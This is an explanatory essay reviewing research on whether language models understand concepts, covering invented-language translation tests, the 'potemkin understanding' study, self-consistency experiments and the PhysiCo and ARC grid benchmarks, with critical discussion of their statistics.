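The forum post *Testing "True" Language Understanding in LLMs*, by an engineering student, proposed a test based on translation. A tester invents two languages, A and B, which express the same small set of concepts. A model learns from text in both but never sees a translation. "Red circle" might be "zix-kol" in A and "nare-tup" in B. If M_A takes an expression in A to its concept, and M_B does the same for B, a model could translate by applying M_A and then M_B in reverse:

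translation = M_B⁻¹(M_A(expression))

The student argued that success would strongly suggest that the model had learned the concepts behind the words.

With a very small set of concepts, though, the task can be impossible. Suppose the languages have words for only two colours and two shapes, and the text mentions all four combinations equally often. Swapping the words for red and blue throughout language A would leave the statistics of its text unchanged, so a model couldn't tell from the text which colour "zix" is. Even a model that knew which words were colours would have four equally good dictionaries (two ways to match the colours times two ways to match the shapes). It would pick the right one a quarter of the time, however well it understood colours and shapes.

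Richer text would remove the tie, because people write about red and blue in different contexts. But then a model might match the words by statistics alone. A commenter on *Is LLM Translation Without Rosetta Stone Possible*, an earlier post about translating a long alien message, compared this to breaking a cipher by counting how often each symbol occurs. They suggested also comparing how often each pair of words appears in the same sentence. Under Piantadosi and Hill's theory, matching relations like these might count as grasping part of the meaning, but Bender and Koller would disagree.

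Google's zero-shot translation system doesn't meet the student's condition, though a commenter on the student's post believed it did. The system can translate between two languages without direct examples, but it learned from translations between each language and a third one, usually English, so it had an indirect dictionary.

Another commenter under the alien post mentioned unsupervised machine translation, which comes closer because it can work from separate texts in each language. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) applied it to a language that AI agents invented to describe pictures. The English translations got low scores, but well above the baseline. Translation is much easier when the new language is related to ones the system has learned. *Decoupled Vocabulary Learning Enables Zero-Shot Translation from Unseen Languages* (2024) trained a system on Romance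 and Germanic languages, then tested it on others it had not been trained to translate. On a 0 to 100 scale of overlap with a human translation, it scored 42.6 for Portuguese talks, 20.7 for Russian, 9.5 for Turkish and 5.6 for Korean.

A model can also know two languages well without connecting them. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on facts, such as where a person was born, in two synthetic languages. The share of facts that appeared in both languages ranged from 0% to 30%. The languages used the same names for people and cities, which made the task easier than the student's. The models recalled more than 99% of facts in the language they had learned them in, but between 40% and 100% in the other language. Facts carried over only when a model had similar internal patterns for both languages. More facts carried over when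 the researchers made each city and year equally common in both languages, without adding translations. Failure in the student's test could therefore depend on such details of the training text.

### How much a failure should change an opinion

A commenter on the alien post pointed out that people couldn't read Egyptian hieroglyphs until they had the Rosetta Stone, which has the same text in Greek. That doesn't show that they lacked the concepts the hieroglyphs expressed. Zhang didn't test people either, so we don't know how many physics students would pass in Decay World.

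Suppose a model that understands a concept has a 10% chance of passing a very hard test, and a model that doesn't understand it has a 1% chance (these numbers are invented). A pass has a likelihood ratio of 10, so it would raise the estimated probability that the model understands from 50% to 91%. A failure has a ratio of about 0.91 (0.90 ÷ 0.99), so it would lower that probability only from 50% to 48%. The easy umbrella test had the opposite problem, because a pass changed the estimate little while a failure changed it a lot.

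Invented concepts make copying unlikely, but they also make the task harder, even for a model that understands them. Researchers could reduce this problem by checking that people can do the task and by counting partial successes. They could also test a model on a concept it has just defined correctly, which would make it harder to blame a failure on the concept being unfamiliar.

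## Correct definitions followed by wrong use

When researchers asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, it correctly answered that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem whose first line ended in "out" and asked it to complete the third, "Lies a lonely cat, sitting ___". "About" would have fitted, but GPT-4o chose "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered that it doesn't. "Soft" sounds a little like "frost" and "lost", which ended the other two lines, so GPT-4o may have tried to rhyme with those instead.

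The example comes from Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They call such failures potemkins, after the Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. Defining a concept is the easiest form of the circumlocution test, so they check whether a model that passes this test can also use the concept.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

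Teachers can't check every way a pupil might use the word "haiku", so they ask a few questions. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who believes a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables (instead of 5, 7 and 5) will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question will reveal the mistake.

To make this precise, they take the set X of all strings of text that are relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function

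f : X → {0, 1}

that gives 1 to each string it counts as valid and 0 to each of the others. One interpretation, f*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation that a person might have, so its other members are the human misunderstandings. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings for which the following holds:

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Only people with the correct interpretation get every question in the keystone set right. The table gives an invented example with three strings and two human misunderstandings.

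| String | Correct interpretation | Person who believes in 5-8-5 | Person who accepts any three lines | A model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | valid | invalid | invalid | valid |
| A poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables | valid | invalid | valid | invalid |
| A poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | invalid | valid | valid | valid |

If people can have only these three interpretations, the definition alone is a keystone set, because neither of the mistaken people accepts it. The model accepts the definition but gets both poems wrong.

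If each string can be either accepted or rejected, three strings allow 2³ = 8 interpretations. Four of these accept the definition, and only one of the four is correct. With 20 strings, one right answer would still leave 524,288 possible interpretations. Asking for a definition therefore tests people's understanding only because people don't hold most of the logically possible interpretations.

Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has potemkin understanding if it matches f* on a keystone set but not everywhere. A keystone set is a valid test for a model if the model can interpret a concept only in ways that people can, which nothing guarantees. Keyon Vafa, one of the researchers, describes a similar case in the Harvard Gazette article *Does AI understand?* A model trained on street directions in Manhattan gave accurate routes 99% of the time. When Vafa's team tried to build a map from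 its routes, they found nonexistent roads and diagonal routes across a right-angled grid. A person who gave directions that well would surely have a better map in mind.

The circumlocution test also assumes that models misunderstand concepts only in the ways that people do. Forbidding more words may make the test harder, but it doesn't guarantee that this assumption is true.

This argument doesn't show that any actual model misunderstands anything, only that a pass isn't proof of understanding. A pass could still be good evidence. The standard is also very strict, because one wrong judgement about any string counts as potemkin understanding. Most people would probably fail it for slant rhyme (near rhyme), which has vague boundaries. It is more useful to ask how often models go wrong.

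### Seven models and 32 concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They chose 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku, nine concepts from game theory, such as the zero-sum game, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Each model defined every concept, and the researchers graded the definitions. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

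- For classifying, they said whether an example was a true instance of the concept. Some literary examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training ended, and economics PhD students wrote the games. For biases, the researchers used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged each post, and the majority decided the label.
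- For generating, they wrote an example that met extra conditions. A model might have to write an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity".
- For editing, they changed or completed an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, their potemkin rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. (The main table in the conference version prints 0.44 for classifying, but this looks like a misprint, because the seven models' rates average 0.55.)

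These figures are on two different scales. A model that tossed a coin would get half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate for classifying:

potemkin rate for classifying = 2 × share of wrong answers

On this doubled scale, a rate of 1 means that a model did no better than guessing, and 0.55 means that about 28% of its answers were wrong. If we assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses, it would be guessing on 55% of the questions. The researchers didn't double the other two rates, because a model can't produce a haiku by guessing between two options. A rate of 0.40 there means that 40% of the answers were wrong.

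The next table undoes the doubling and gives the percentage of wrong answers in each domain, averaged over the seven models.

| Domain | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |

The 71% error rate for generating games stands out, and Gemini and Qwen got all of theirs wrong. But a program checked these games for the extra conditions as well as the concept, so a model could fail with a valid zero-sum game that broke one of the conditions. Some prompts set a condition that seems impossible to meet, asking for a symmetric game in which no payoff appeared twice, even across players. Players in a symmetric game get the same payoffs when they swap roles, so every number has to appear twice. Excluding game theory lowers the error rate for generating from 40% to about 28%.

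The models were good at writing examples of biases but bad at judging them, perhaps more because of the examples than the models. A model writing its own example can choose a clear case of the sunk cost fallacy, but a Reddit post it has to judge, such as one about a row with a boyfriend, may be ambiguous, and its label may come from a two-to-one vote. Some of the 35% could be reasonable disagreements with the psychologists.

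Other mistakes are harder to excuse. GPT-4o correctly explained what uncles and nephews are, but answered incorrectly when the researchers asked whether a family with no nephews contained an uncle and his nephew. Another model correctly defined a slant rhyme but gave "glow" and "leather" as an example. The researchers picked these cases because people wouldn't make such mistakes, so the cases show that strange failures happen but not how common they are.

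### How little a correct definition adds

A correct definition could change an opinion only slightly in this study, because the models nearly always gave one. Suppose that the models understood half of the concepts. Even if every wrong definition came from a concept that the model didn't understand, the share of understood concepts among those defined correctly would be

0.50 ÷ 0.942 ≈ 0.53

A pass would raise the estimate from 50% to 53% at most, whatever "understand" means here. We can't determine from the potemkin rate whether a pass would raise the estimate at all. We would have to compare the errors after correct definitions with the errors after wrong ones, and there were few wrong definitions.

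Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a single definition may be too short a test even for people. We might not believe a student understands the quadratic formula until we see them use it a few times. They therefore simulated longer tests, leaving out models that did no better than chance. They counted a concept as understood if the model correctly classified ten further examples. By this measure, the models understood 19% of the concepts they had defined correctly, and 40% of those for which they had also classified four examples correctly.

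The researchers call this gain modest, but it is much larger than the most the definition could have contributed, which by the same reasoning was about one percentage point. Ten correct answers in a row is also a demanding standard, since a model that was right 90% of the time would meet it only 35% of the time. But if every question had carried the same 28% risk of error, only about 4% of concepts would have passed, so the mistakes were probably concentrated in certain concepts and the models used others quite reliably.

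### Models that judge their own examples

A model that misuses a concept might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, like the person who thinks a haiku has a 5-8-5 syllable pattern, or it might have no stable idea at all. To tell which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models (the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini) to write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a new session, they showed each example to the model that had written it and asked whether it fit the concept. A model with no stable idea might offer "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme and later deny that they are one.

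The paper doubles the share of disagreements, as it did for classifying, and calls the result incoherence. Incoherence averaged 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 account for much of this. They contradicted themselves on nearly a third of their examples, and on game theory Claude did so slightly more than half the time. Each of the other seven models contradicted itself less than 10% of the time.

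The researchers conclude that potemkins reflect incoherent concepts, not just wrong ones. That fits GPT-4o, but not Qwen. Qwen had the highest error rates for classifying and generating, yet it contradicted itself only about 6% of the time, as we would expect if its concepts were mostly stable and often wrong. Consistency also doesn't make a model right, since one that accepted "glow" and "leather" as a slant rhyme both times would count as perfectly coherent.

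Another automated test covered more subjects, using questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and grade its answers in a separate session. It also had to write and grade a subtly wrong version of each answer, so that it couldn't do well by approving everything. The models' grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time, or 0.62 after doubling.

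In one published example, a Claude model correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about how two people are related if one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It answered that they were third cousins, but later graded that answer as wrong. The answer was right, because the great-grandchildren of two brothers are third cousins.

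Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound on the potemkin rate because the test misses cases where a model approves its own wrong answers. But the test can also overcount. If a model's "subtly wrong" version is still correct, and the model rightly approves it, the test records a potemkin. The model failed to introduce an error, but it may still understand the concept. Careless arithmetic would also count as a potemkin. The 31% is better described as the rate at which models fail to write and grade answers consistently.

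### Objections from a LessWrong critic

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, disputes that people who can define a concept necessarily understand it. Students memorise definitions to pass exams without being able to apply them, and many people can give examples of a concept they can't define.

This is a good objection to using definitions as a keystone set, especially in subjects that people study for exams. Few people memorize a definition of "umbrella", but many economics students have memorized one for Pareto optimality. The logical argument still holds, because if people can recite a definition without understanding it, the definition isn't a keystone set and the tester needs more questions. But the circumlocution test would be less reliable, because a description would then be weaker evidence of understanding even in people.

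The critic also objects that the study had no human baseline. Without one, we can't tell how much of the gap is specific to models. If people who could define "catastrophizing" also mislabelled a third of the Reddit posts, the models' errors on those posts would be unremarkable. Counting how often each psychologist disagreed with the other two could provide part of a baseline. But a human baseline matters less if we only want to know whether a model's good description predicts good use, because a model that misuses a concept 40% of the time is unreliable with it even if people do no better.

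The last complaint is that Mancoridis and colleagues doubled their figures because they "just wanted to make the numbers bigger". The critic halves all three columns to recover the plain error rates, but the researchers say they doubled only the values for classifying.

| Task | Published potemkin rate | Critic's error rate | Correct error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 28% | 28% |
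| Generating | 0.40 | 20% | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 20% | 40% |

The detailed results confirm that the critic is wrong to say the published error rate for generating examples was already doubled. Each model wrote one example for each of the nine game theory concepts, and GPT-4o's published rate was 0.78, which is seven wrong out of nine. If that rate were already doubled, GPT-4o would have got three and a half examples wrong, which is impossible.

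The critic is right that the scaling confuses readers. The main table's caption describes the potemkin rate as the percentage of questions answered incorrectly, which is untrue of the first column. The critic guessed that people's error rates are probably below 20–30% and saw the results as some evidence that models generalise badly. The correct figures of 28–40% make that evidence stronger.

The critic was also puzzled that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, contradicted themselves less but did no better on the MMLU test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 for incoherence and 0.50 on the MMLU test, compared with 0.13 and 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3 (lower is better on both). *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) suggests an explanation. Its researchers added trivial flaws to the reasoning in maths solutions without changing the correct final answer. Reasoning models often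 overlooked the flaws, and they often judged a solution by working out the answer themselves. A model that grades this way would recognise a clear example of a haiku but approve a subtly wrong explanation that reaches the right answer.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have tested the leading models of 2026 with the main experiment, in which a model defines a concept and then uses it. The closest follow-up, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), extended the self-judging test to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models named 491 concepts behind questions from existing tests, then produced examples and checked them. The table shows some of the results on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

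| What the model wrote and then checked | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | All ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid example | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| An invalid example | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| A list of valid examples | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

For yes-or-no questions, this score is 1 minus the incoherence score of the earlier study. The first two rows average 0.78 across all ten models, which corresponds to an incoherence of 0.22, the same as the earlier average. This match doesn't show whether models have improved, because the two studies used different concepts and prompts. The score evidently depends a great deal on how researchers set up the test. GPT-4o was the least coherent model in the 2025 study but came close to perfect agreement on several tests of this kind in the 2026 study.

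Mancoridis and Hitzig give a reason to doubt the LessWrong critic's suggestion that incoherence might be an interesting way to measure deep understanding. They compared the ten models on medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, and found that the more self-consistent models tended to repeat more of these mistakes, even after allowing for scores on a medical exam. The pattern held only between models; within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it. With only ten models, the result is far from conclusive, but it fits the point that a model can be self-consistent and wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig add that some of the self-consistency may come from a general tendency to say yes.

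*KLEAR* (2026) tested eight models on sets of Korean questions that required the same knowledge but increasingly difficult uses of it. When the prompt included the necessary knowledge, seven of the models answered 83% to 100% of the middle-level questions correctly. On the hardest level, accuracy across all eight ranged from 63% to 94%. Telling the models how to apply the knowledge raised this by 3 to 15 percentage points. This is stronger evidence of a gap between having knowledge and using it than the potemkin study provides, because the prompt supplied the necessary facts, so a lack of them can't explain the errors.

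Models can also use a concept that they fail to describe. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), models played a market game in which they had to describe a good strategy and carry it out. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of trials but acted correctly in only one of 135. The newer GPT-5-mini did better, and in one of the five conditions its descriptions and actions were each correct in 26% of trials. The researchers say this closes the gap between describing and acting. But their table gives a gap of 15% for that condition, apparently the share of trials with a right description and a wrong action. If so, there must have been just as many trials with a wrong description and a right action. Like Gemini in Zhang's invented worlds, GPT-5-mini could sometimes do what it couldn't describe, so a failed description doesn't show that a model can't use a concept.

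Models can also fail to recognise a bad definition. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on standard definitions that the researchers had falsified, sometimes by deleting an essential part. One definition described a system whose interaction with the user resembles a human dialogue, and none of the models noticed when the false version left out the user. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. The researchers suspect that large models know enough to fill in the missing part without flagging it. Similarly, a strong guesser in Taboo might name the right word from an incomplete description.

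Researchers disagree about whether the gap will last. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that language models use separate pathways to explain a principle and to carry it out, because of how they are built. If that is right, the gap should persist as models of the same design improve. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), a study of AI agents in the video game Minecraft, reports that the gap in applying general knowledge is shrinking rapidly for the leading models. This is evidence against a fixed limit, though success in Minecraft might not carry over to rhyme schemes.

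In most of these studies, both the definition and the examples were text, so phrases the model had learned from text could help it with both. Testers can make it harder to rely on such phrases by showing the examples in another form, as researchers have done by drawing physics concepts as grids of cells.

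## Physical concepts shown as grids of cells

A model that has learned only the usual phrases about gravity should do badly when gravity is shown without words. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test called PhysiCo around this idea in *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder*. It covers 52 concepts from high-school physics, such as gravity, buoyancy and inertia, and tests them both in words and in small coloured grids.

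### Masked definitions

In the main word test, a model reads a definition with the concept's name masked and picks the concept from four options. The researchers also masked some closely related terms, such as "Isaac Newton" in the definition of gravity and "Newton's first law of motion" in the definition of inertia. The task is like guessing a word in the game Taboo when the describer has only a few forbidden words.

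Masking leaves most of the common phrasing in place. The published example for inertia still includes the idea that an object at rest will stay at rest, and it mentions seatbelts and the trick of pulling a tablecloth from under the dishes. A model could connect these with "inertia" by word association alone. GPT-3.5 chose the right concept 97.3% of the time and GPT-4 95.0%, while the smaller open models Llama-3 and Mistral scored 88.5% and 81.0%.

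The models also wrote their own descriptions, and annotators found no factual errors in those by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3. The researchers then masked the names in each model's descriptions and had the same model guess the concept from four options. GPT-4 was right 99.8% of the time, so it would count as understanding nearly all the concepts if this easy test were enough to show understanding.

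GPT-4's descriptions also covered 90% of the properties and examples that the grids later depicted, and the models supplied most of the rest when the researchers asked for more. A failure on the grids is therefore unlikely to mean that the model never learned the relevant fact.

### An apple falling in a grid

One gravity item shows an apple falling from a tree. The version below has an invented layout but uses PhysiCo's colour code, in which 0 is black, 2 is red, 3 is green and 9 is brown.

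```
Before            After
0 3 3 3 0         0 3 3 3 0
3 3 3 3 3         3 3 3 3 3
0 0 9 2 0         0 0 9 0 0
0 0 9 0 0         0 0 9 0 0
0 0 9 0 0         0 0 9 2 0
```

The red apple starts just under the leaves and ends on the ground beside the trunk. A model gets three before-and-after pairs that depict the same concept, and again chooses from four options. Text-only models get the grids as rows of numbers, and models that accept images get a picture. Other gravity items are harder. One shows a parabola, the path of a thrown ball, and another illustrates that gravity weakens with the square of the distance.

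Five annotators drew 1,200 such pairs, which make up 400 core items. Another 200 items come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles François Chollet published in 2019. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of grids and applies it to a new grid. The annotators went through 500 of these puzzles and labelled those that reminded them of a physical concept, such as a mirror or a laser.

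For each item, three people who had not helped design the test chose from the same four options. They could ask GPT-4o to define any concept they were unsure of. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Solver | Form of the grids | Core items, first half | Core items, second half | Items from ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | numbers | 26.5 | 24.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4 | numbers | 41.3 | 28.2 | 38.3 |
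| GPT-4o | numbers | 34.0 | 31.3 | 35.5 |
| o3-mini | numbers | 46.0 | 46.5 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | numbers | 41.5 | 29.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o | pictures | 52.3 | 45.2 | 36.5 |
| o1 | pictures | 53.0 | 42.5 | 34.5 |
| People | same as the models | 92.0 | 89.5 | 77.8 |

Guessing would score 25%. The best model scored 39 points below people on the first half of the core items and 43 points below on the second, so the paper gives the gap as about 40 points. On the ARC items, the gap was 23 points. These items are more subjective, and in a sample of them, people thought that about one in ten had no fitting answer among the four options.

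The raw scores overstate how many concepts the models recognised, because they include many correct guesses. If we assume that a solver either recognises the concept or guesses, o3-mini's score of 46.5% implies that it recognised 29% of the concepts, compared with 86% for people.

### From a low score to a "stochastic parrot"

Yu and colleagues conclude that the models are "stochastic parrots" about these concepts. Emily Bender and colleagues introduced this phrase in 2021 for systems that string words together from correlations without understanding them. Yu and colleagues argue that the models can define the concepts, so they have the knowledge, and that people find the grids easy, so the items are fair. If the unfamiliar format isn't to blame either, the models must lack understanding.

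GPT-3.5 is the strongest example for this argument. It did slightly better than GPT-4 on the masked definitions but scored at about chance on the grids, so its score in words did not predict its failure on the grids. The potemkin study found a similar gap with questions in text, but common phrasing is much less help with a grid of numbers.

"Understanding" may not be the right name for what GPT-4 lacked. Yu and colleagues based their two levels on Bloom's taxonomy, which Summers-Stay also used to defend GPT-2. They put explaining an idea in one's own words in the lower level, where GPT-4 performed almost perfectly, and skills such as applying and analysing in the harder one. Summers-Stay could accept all of their results and still say that GPT-4 comprehends gravity but is poor at applying it.

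The results for photographs also complicate the conclusion. The researchers collected 100 pictures from Google Images showing the same properties as the grids, and GPT-4o picked the right concept for 93.7% of them. Bender and Koller's argument suggests that a model should have to connect words with something other than words, and GPT-4o did that here. A sceptic can reply that web pictures of refraction usually appear near the word "refraction", so the model may have memorised those pictures too. Two open models, InternVL and LLaVA, scored only about 66%, and Yu and colleagues suggest that some of the pictures were missing from those models' training data.

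### Are the grids just hard to read?

A model could understand gravity and still not notice that a 2 has moved from the third row of a grid to the fifth. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that people also find an ARC puzzle far harder as rows of numbers, even when it is easy as a picture. The PhysiCo paper reports that people received the same inputs as the models, but does not specify whether those inputs were numbers or pictures.

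Yu and colleagues ran several experiments to rule out this explanation. In one, annotators checked whether GPT-4o could describe the objects in 60 pairs of grids, including their shapes, colours and positions. It was right 86.7% of the time, which matches 52 pairs out of 60. That sounds high, but each item has three pairs. If errors are independent, GPT-4o would read all three correctly in only 65% of items. Suppose that it then recognised the concept as often as people do (92%) and otherwise guessed:

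expected score = 0.65 × 92% + 0.35 × 25% ≈ 69%

GPT-4o scored 52% on the first half of the core items. On these assumptions, misreading would account for 23 points of the 40-point gap between it and people. The true share is probably smaller, because a model can often recognise a concept from two pairs out of three. The check is therefore consistent with a real weakness in recognising concepts, but it doesn't support dismissing the format.

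Another experiment added worked examples to GPT-4's prompt, using grids for other concepts and giving the answers. The examples should have helped if unfamiliarity were the problem, but GPT-4's score on the core items fell from 41.3% to 39.5% with three examples and 32.8% with nine. Yu and colleagues read this as evidence that unfamiliarity isn't the problem. But nine examples add dozens of grids of digits to the prompt, and a model that has trouble reading such grids might well do worse with more of them.

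The researchers also gave Mistral and Llama-3 extra training on grids. One version used questions about features of 3,000 new pairs, such as a grid's size and the positions of a shape's corners. The other used ARC itself. Both models scored between 21% and 26% before and after training, about the same as guessing. This result is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report whether the training made the models any better at reading grids. If it didn't, difficulty reading grids could still explain the low scores. These were also the weakest models in the study, so their failure is weak evidence about GPT-4o.

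A final experiment tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 80 of the ARC items after showing them solved core items for the same concepts. Their scores fell by about three percentage points, or two or three items. Yu and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign of superficial learning, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The experiments therefore don't exclude the rival explanation, and the main results give it some support. GPT-4o scored 52.3% on the first half of the core items when given pictures and 34.0% when given numbers. On the second half, it scored 45.2% with pictures and 31.3% with numbers. The model and the concepts were the same with both kinds of input, so the form of the input made a difference of 14 to 18 points.

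### Different concepts fail in different forms

Scores vary widely from one concept to another, whereas we would expect a model with no understanding of physical concepts beyond their descriptions to do about equally badly on all of them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five concepts, with about ten items each.

| Concept | GPT-4, numbers | GPT-4o, pictures | o1, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
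| Gravity | 60 | 33 | 80 |
| Buoyancy | 43 | 100 | 100 |
| Refraction | 20 | 83 | 100 |
| Inertia | 80 | 7 | 10 |
| Image formation by light | 10 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o got every buoyancy item right and almost every inertia item wrong, although it can define both concepts. With so few items, each score is imprecise, and some high scores may come from a model's bias toward a particular answer. But a score of 100% on buoyancy, where guessing would give 25%, is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model only repeats descriptions of the concept. The items on image formation may be poorly suited to testing models, or may depend on drawing conventions that people learn from textbooks.

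DeepSeek-R1 failed for a different reason. It did better than any other model on the ARC items (55.0%) but scored close to chance on the second half of the core items (29.5%). Yu and colleagues found that R1 tended to work out an exact rule and use it to predict each "after" grid. This works for ARC, where the rule determines every cell, but not for a drawing of a falling apple, which could land a cell further to the left and still depict gravity. The researchers thought that a better prompt might help. Because R1 was solving the wrong task, its low score is weak evidence about whether it understands gravity.

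### Describing the grid first

One way to separate reading a grid from understanding it is to put the grid into words before the model tries to solve the puzzle. Wang and colleagues did this for three sets of visual puzzles. A model described each picture without seeing the others, so the description couldn't contain hints about the rule. A model then used these descriptions to help solve the puzzle.

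On Mini-ARC, which has smaller grids than ARC, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 8% to 20%. On ACRE, a set of puzzles about which objects make a board light up, the weaker model LLaVA-1.5 rose from 22% to 34.5% with its own descriptions and to 82.5% with GPT-4o's. LLaVA-1.5 could evidently do most of the reasoning when a better model described the images.

Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of the failures to misreading. This probably overstates the role of misreading, because they assigned each failure to the earliest mistake. If a model misread a grid but would have missed the rule anyway, they counted only the misreading. GPT-4o also failed four out of five Mini-ARC puzzles even when it had descriptions.

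Yu and colleagues tried something similar by asking GPT-4o to describe the objects in the grids before choosing a concept. It scored 50.7% on the first half of the core items, compared with 52.3% without the descriptions. This is their best evidence that reading the grids wasn't the main obstacle, but it isn't conclusive, because GPT-4o wrote the descriptions itself and would have carried its misreadings into its answers. The results for LLaVA-1.5 suggest that accurate descriptions from another source could have helped far more.

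But accurate descriptions would spoil the test in another way, because a model could choose the right answer from word statistics. For example, "A red object moves from the branches to the bottom of the picture" is nearly a stock description of gravity. Putting the grid into words removes the problem of reading it, but brings back the common phrasing that the grids were supposed to exclude. A tester can partly avoid this by using neutral wording, such as "the cell with value 2 moves from row 3 to row 5".

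### The right idea and the wrong grid

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) directly compared numbers and pictures as forms of input in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler ARC-style benchmark covering 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". OpenAI's o3 completed 77.1% of the grids correctly when they were given as numbers and 5.6% when they were given as pictures. People, who saw pictures, completed 73.0% correctly.

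Pictures hurt o3 here but helped GPT-4o in PhysiCo, probably because completing a grid takes more precision than naming a concept. A model can name a concept if it sees roughly what happened, but to complete a grid it has to get the size and every cell right. Beger and colleagues found that the models often misjudged the size of a grid in a picture.

The models also had to state the rule in words, and the researchers judged whether it captured the intended idea. When the grids were shown as pictures, models often stated the right idea but couldn't produce the right grid, so their low scores understated what they had grasped. The scores overstated their grasp when the grids were given as numbers. In one puzzle, the task was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first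 two. This rule fitted all the examples but didn't use the objects' positions, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

### Progress on ARC puzzles since 2025

The newest models in the PhysiCo paper date from January 2025, and scores for the leading models of 2026 don't seem to be available. But models have improved very quickly on related puzzles. Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3% on the puzzle set of that name, a harder successor to ARC. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

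A model that can complete such puzzles must be able to read grids, so an unfamiliar format would no longer explain a failure on PhysiCo. If GPT-6.2 Astra failed it, we would have much better evidence than Yu and colleagues had in 2025 that a model doesn't connect the concept with the pattern. The progress also counts against their suggestion that models score poorly on grids because of a deficiency intrinsic to how developers train them, but only indirectly, because the tasks differ.

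It doesn't follow that GPT-6.2 Astra would pass. To complete a grid in which a red cell drops to the bottom row, a model needs only the rule "move the red cell down until it reaches the edge". It doesn't have to connect that rule with apples, planets or the word "gravity". PhysiCo tests that connection and doesn't require a completed grid. DeepSeek-R1's results show that a model can be good at finding exact rules but poor at naming what a loose drawing depicts. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) says that ARC tests something much closer to visual abstraction than to the reasoning that scientists put into words. If that is right, *ARC-AGI-2* scores also measure a narrower ability than their name suggests.

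Recent work on open models suggests that finding a rule and grasping the concept behind it are separate steps. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts. The best open model they tested, the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5, completed 63.5% of the test grids correctly. But each puzzle had ten test grids, and every model got all ten right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles, so one correct grid is weak evidence that a model has found the rule.

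Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal patterns were similar for puzzles that involved the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, even when the puzzles had quite different rules. The patterns grouped puzzles much less by concepts such as "inside and outside". A model like this might represent that something moved in the apple grid without representing anything that distinguishes gravity from a push.

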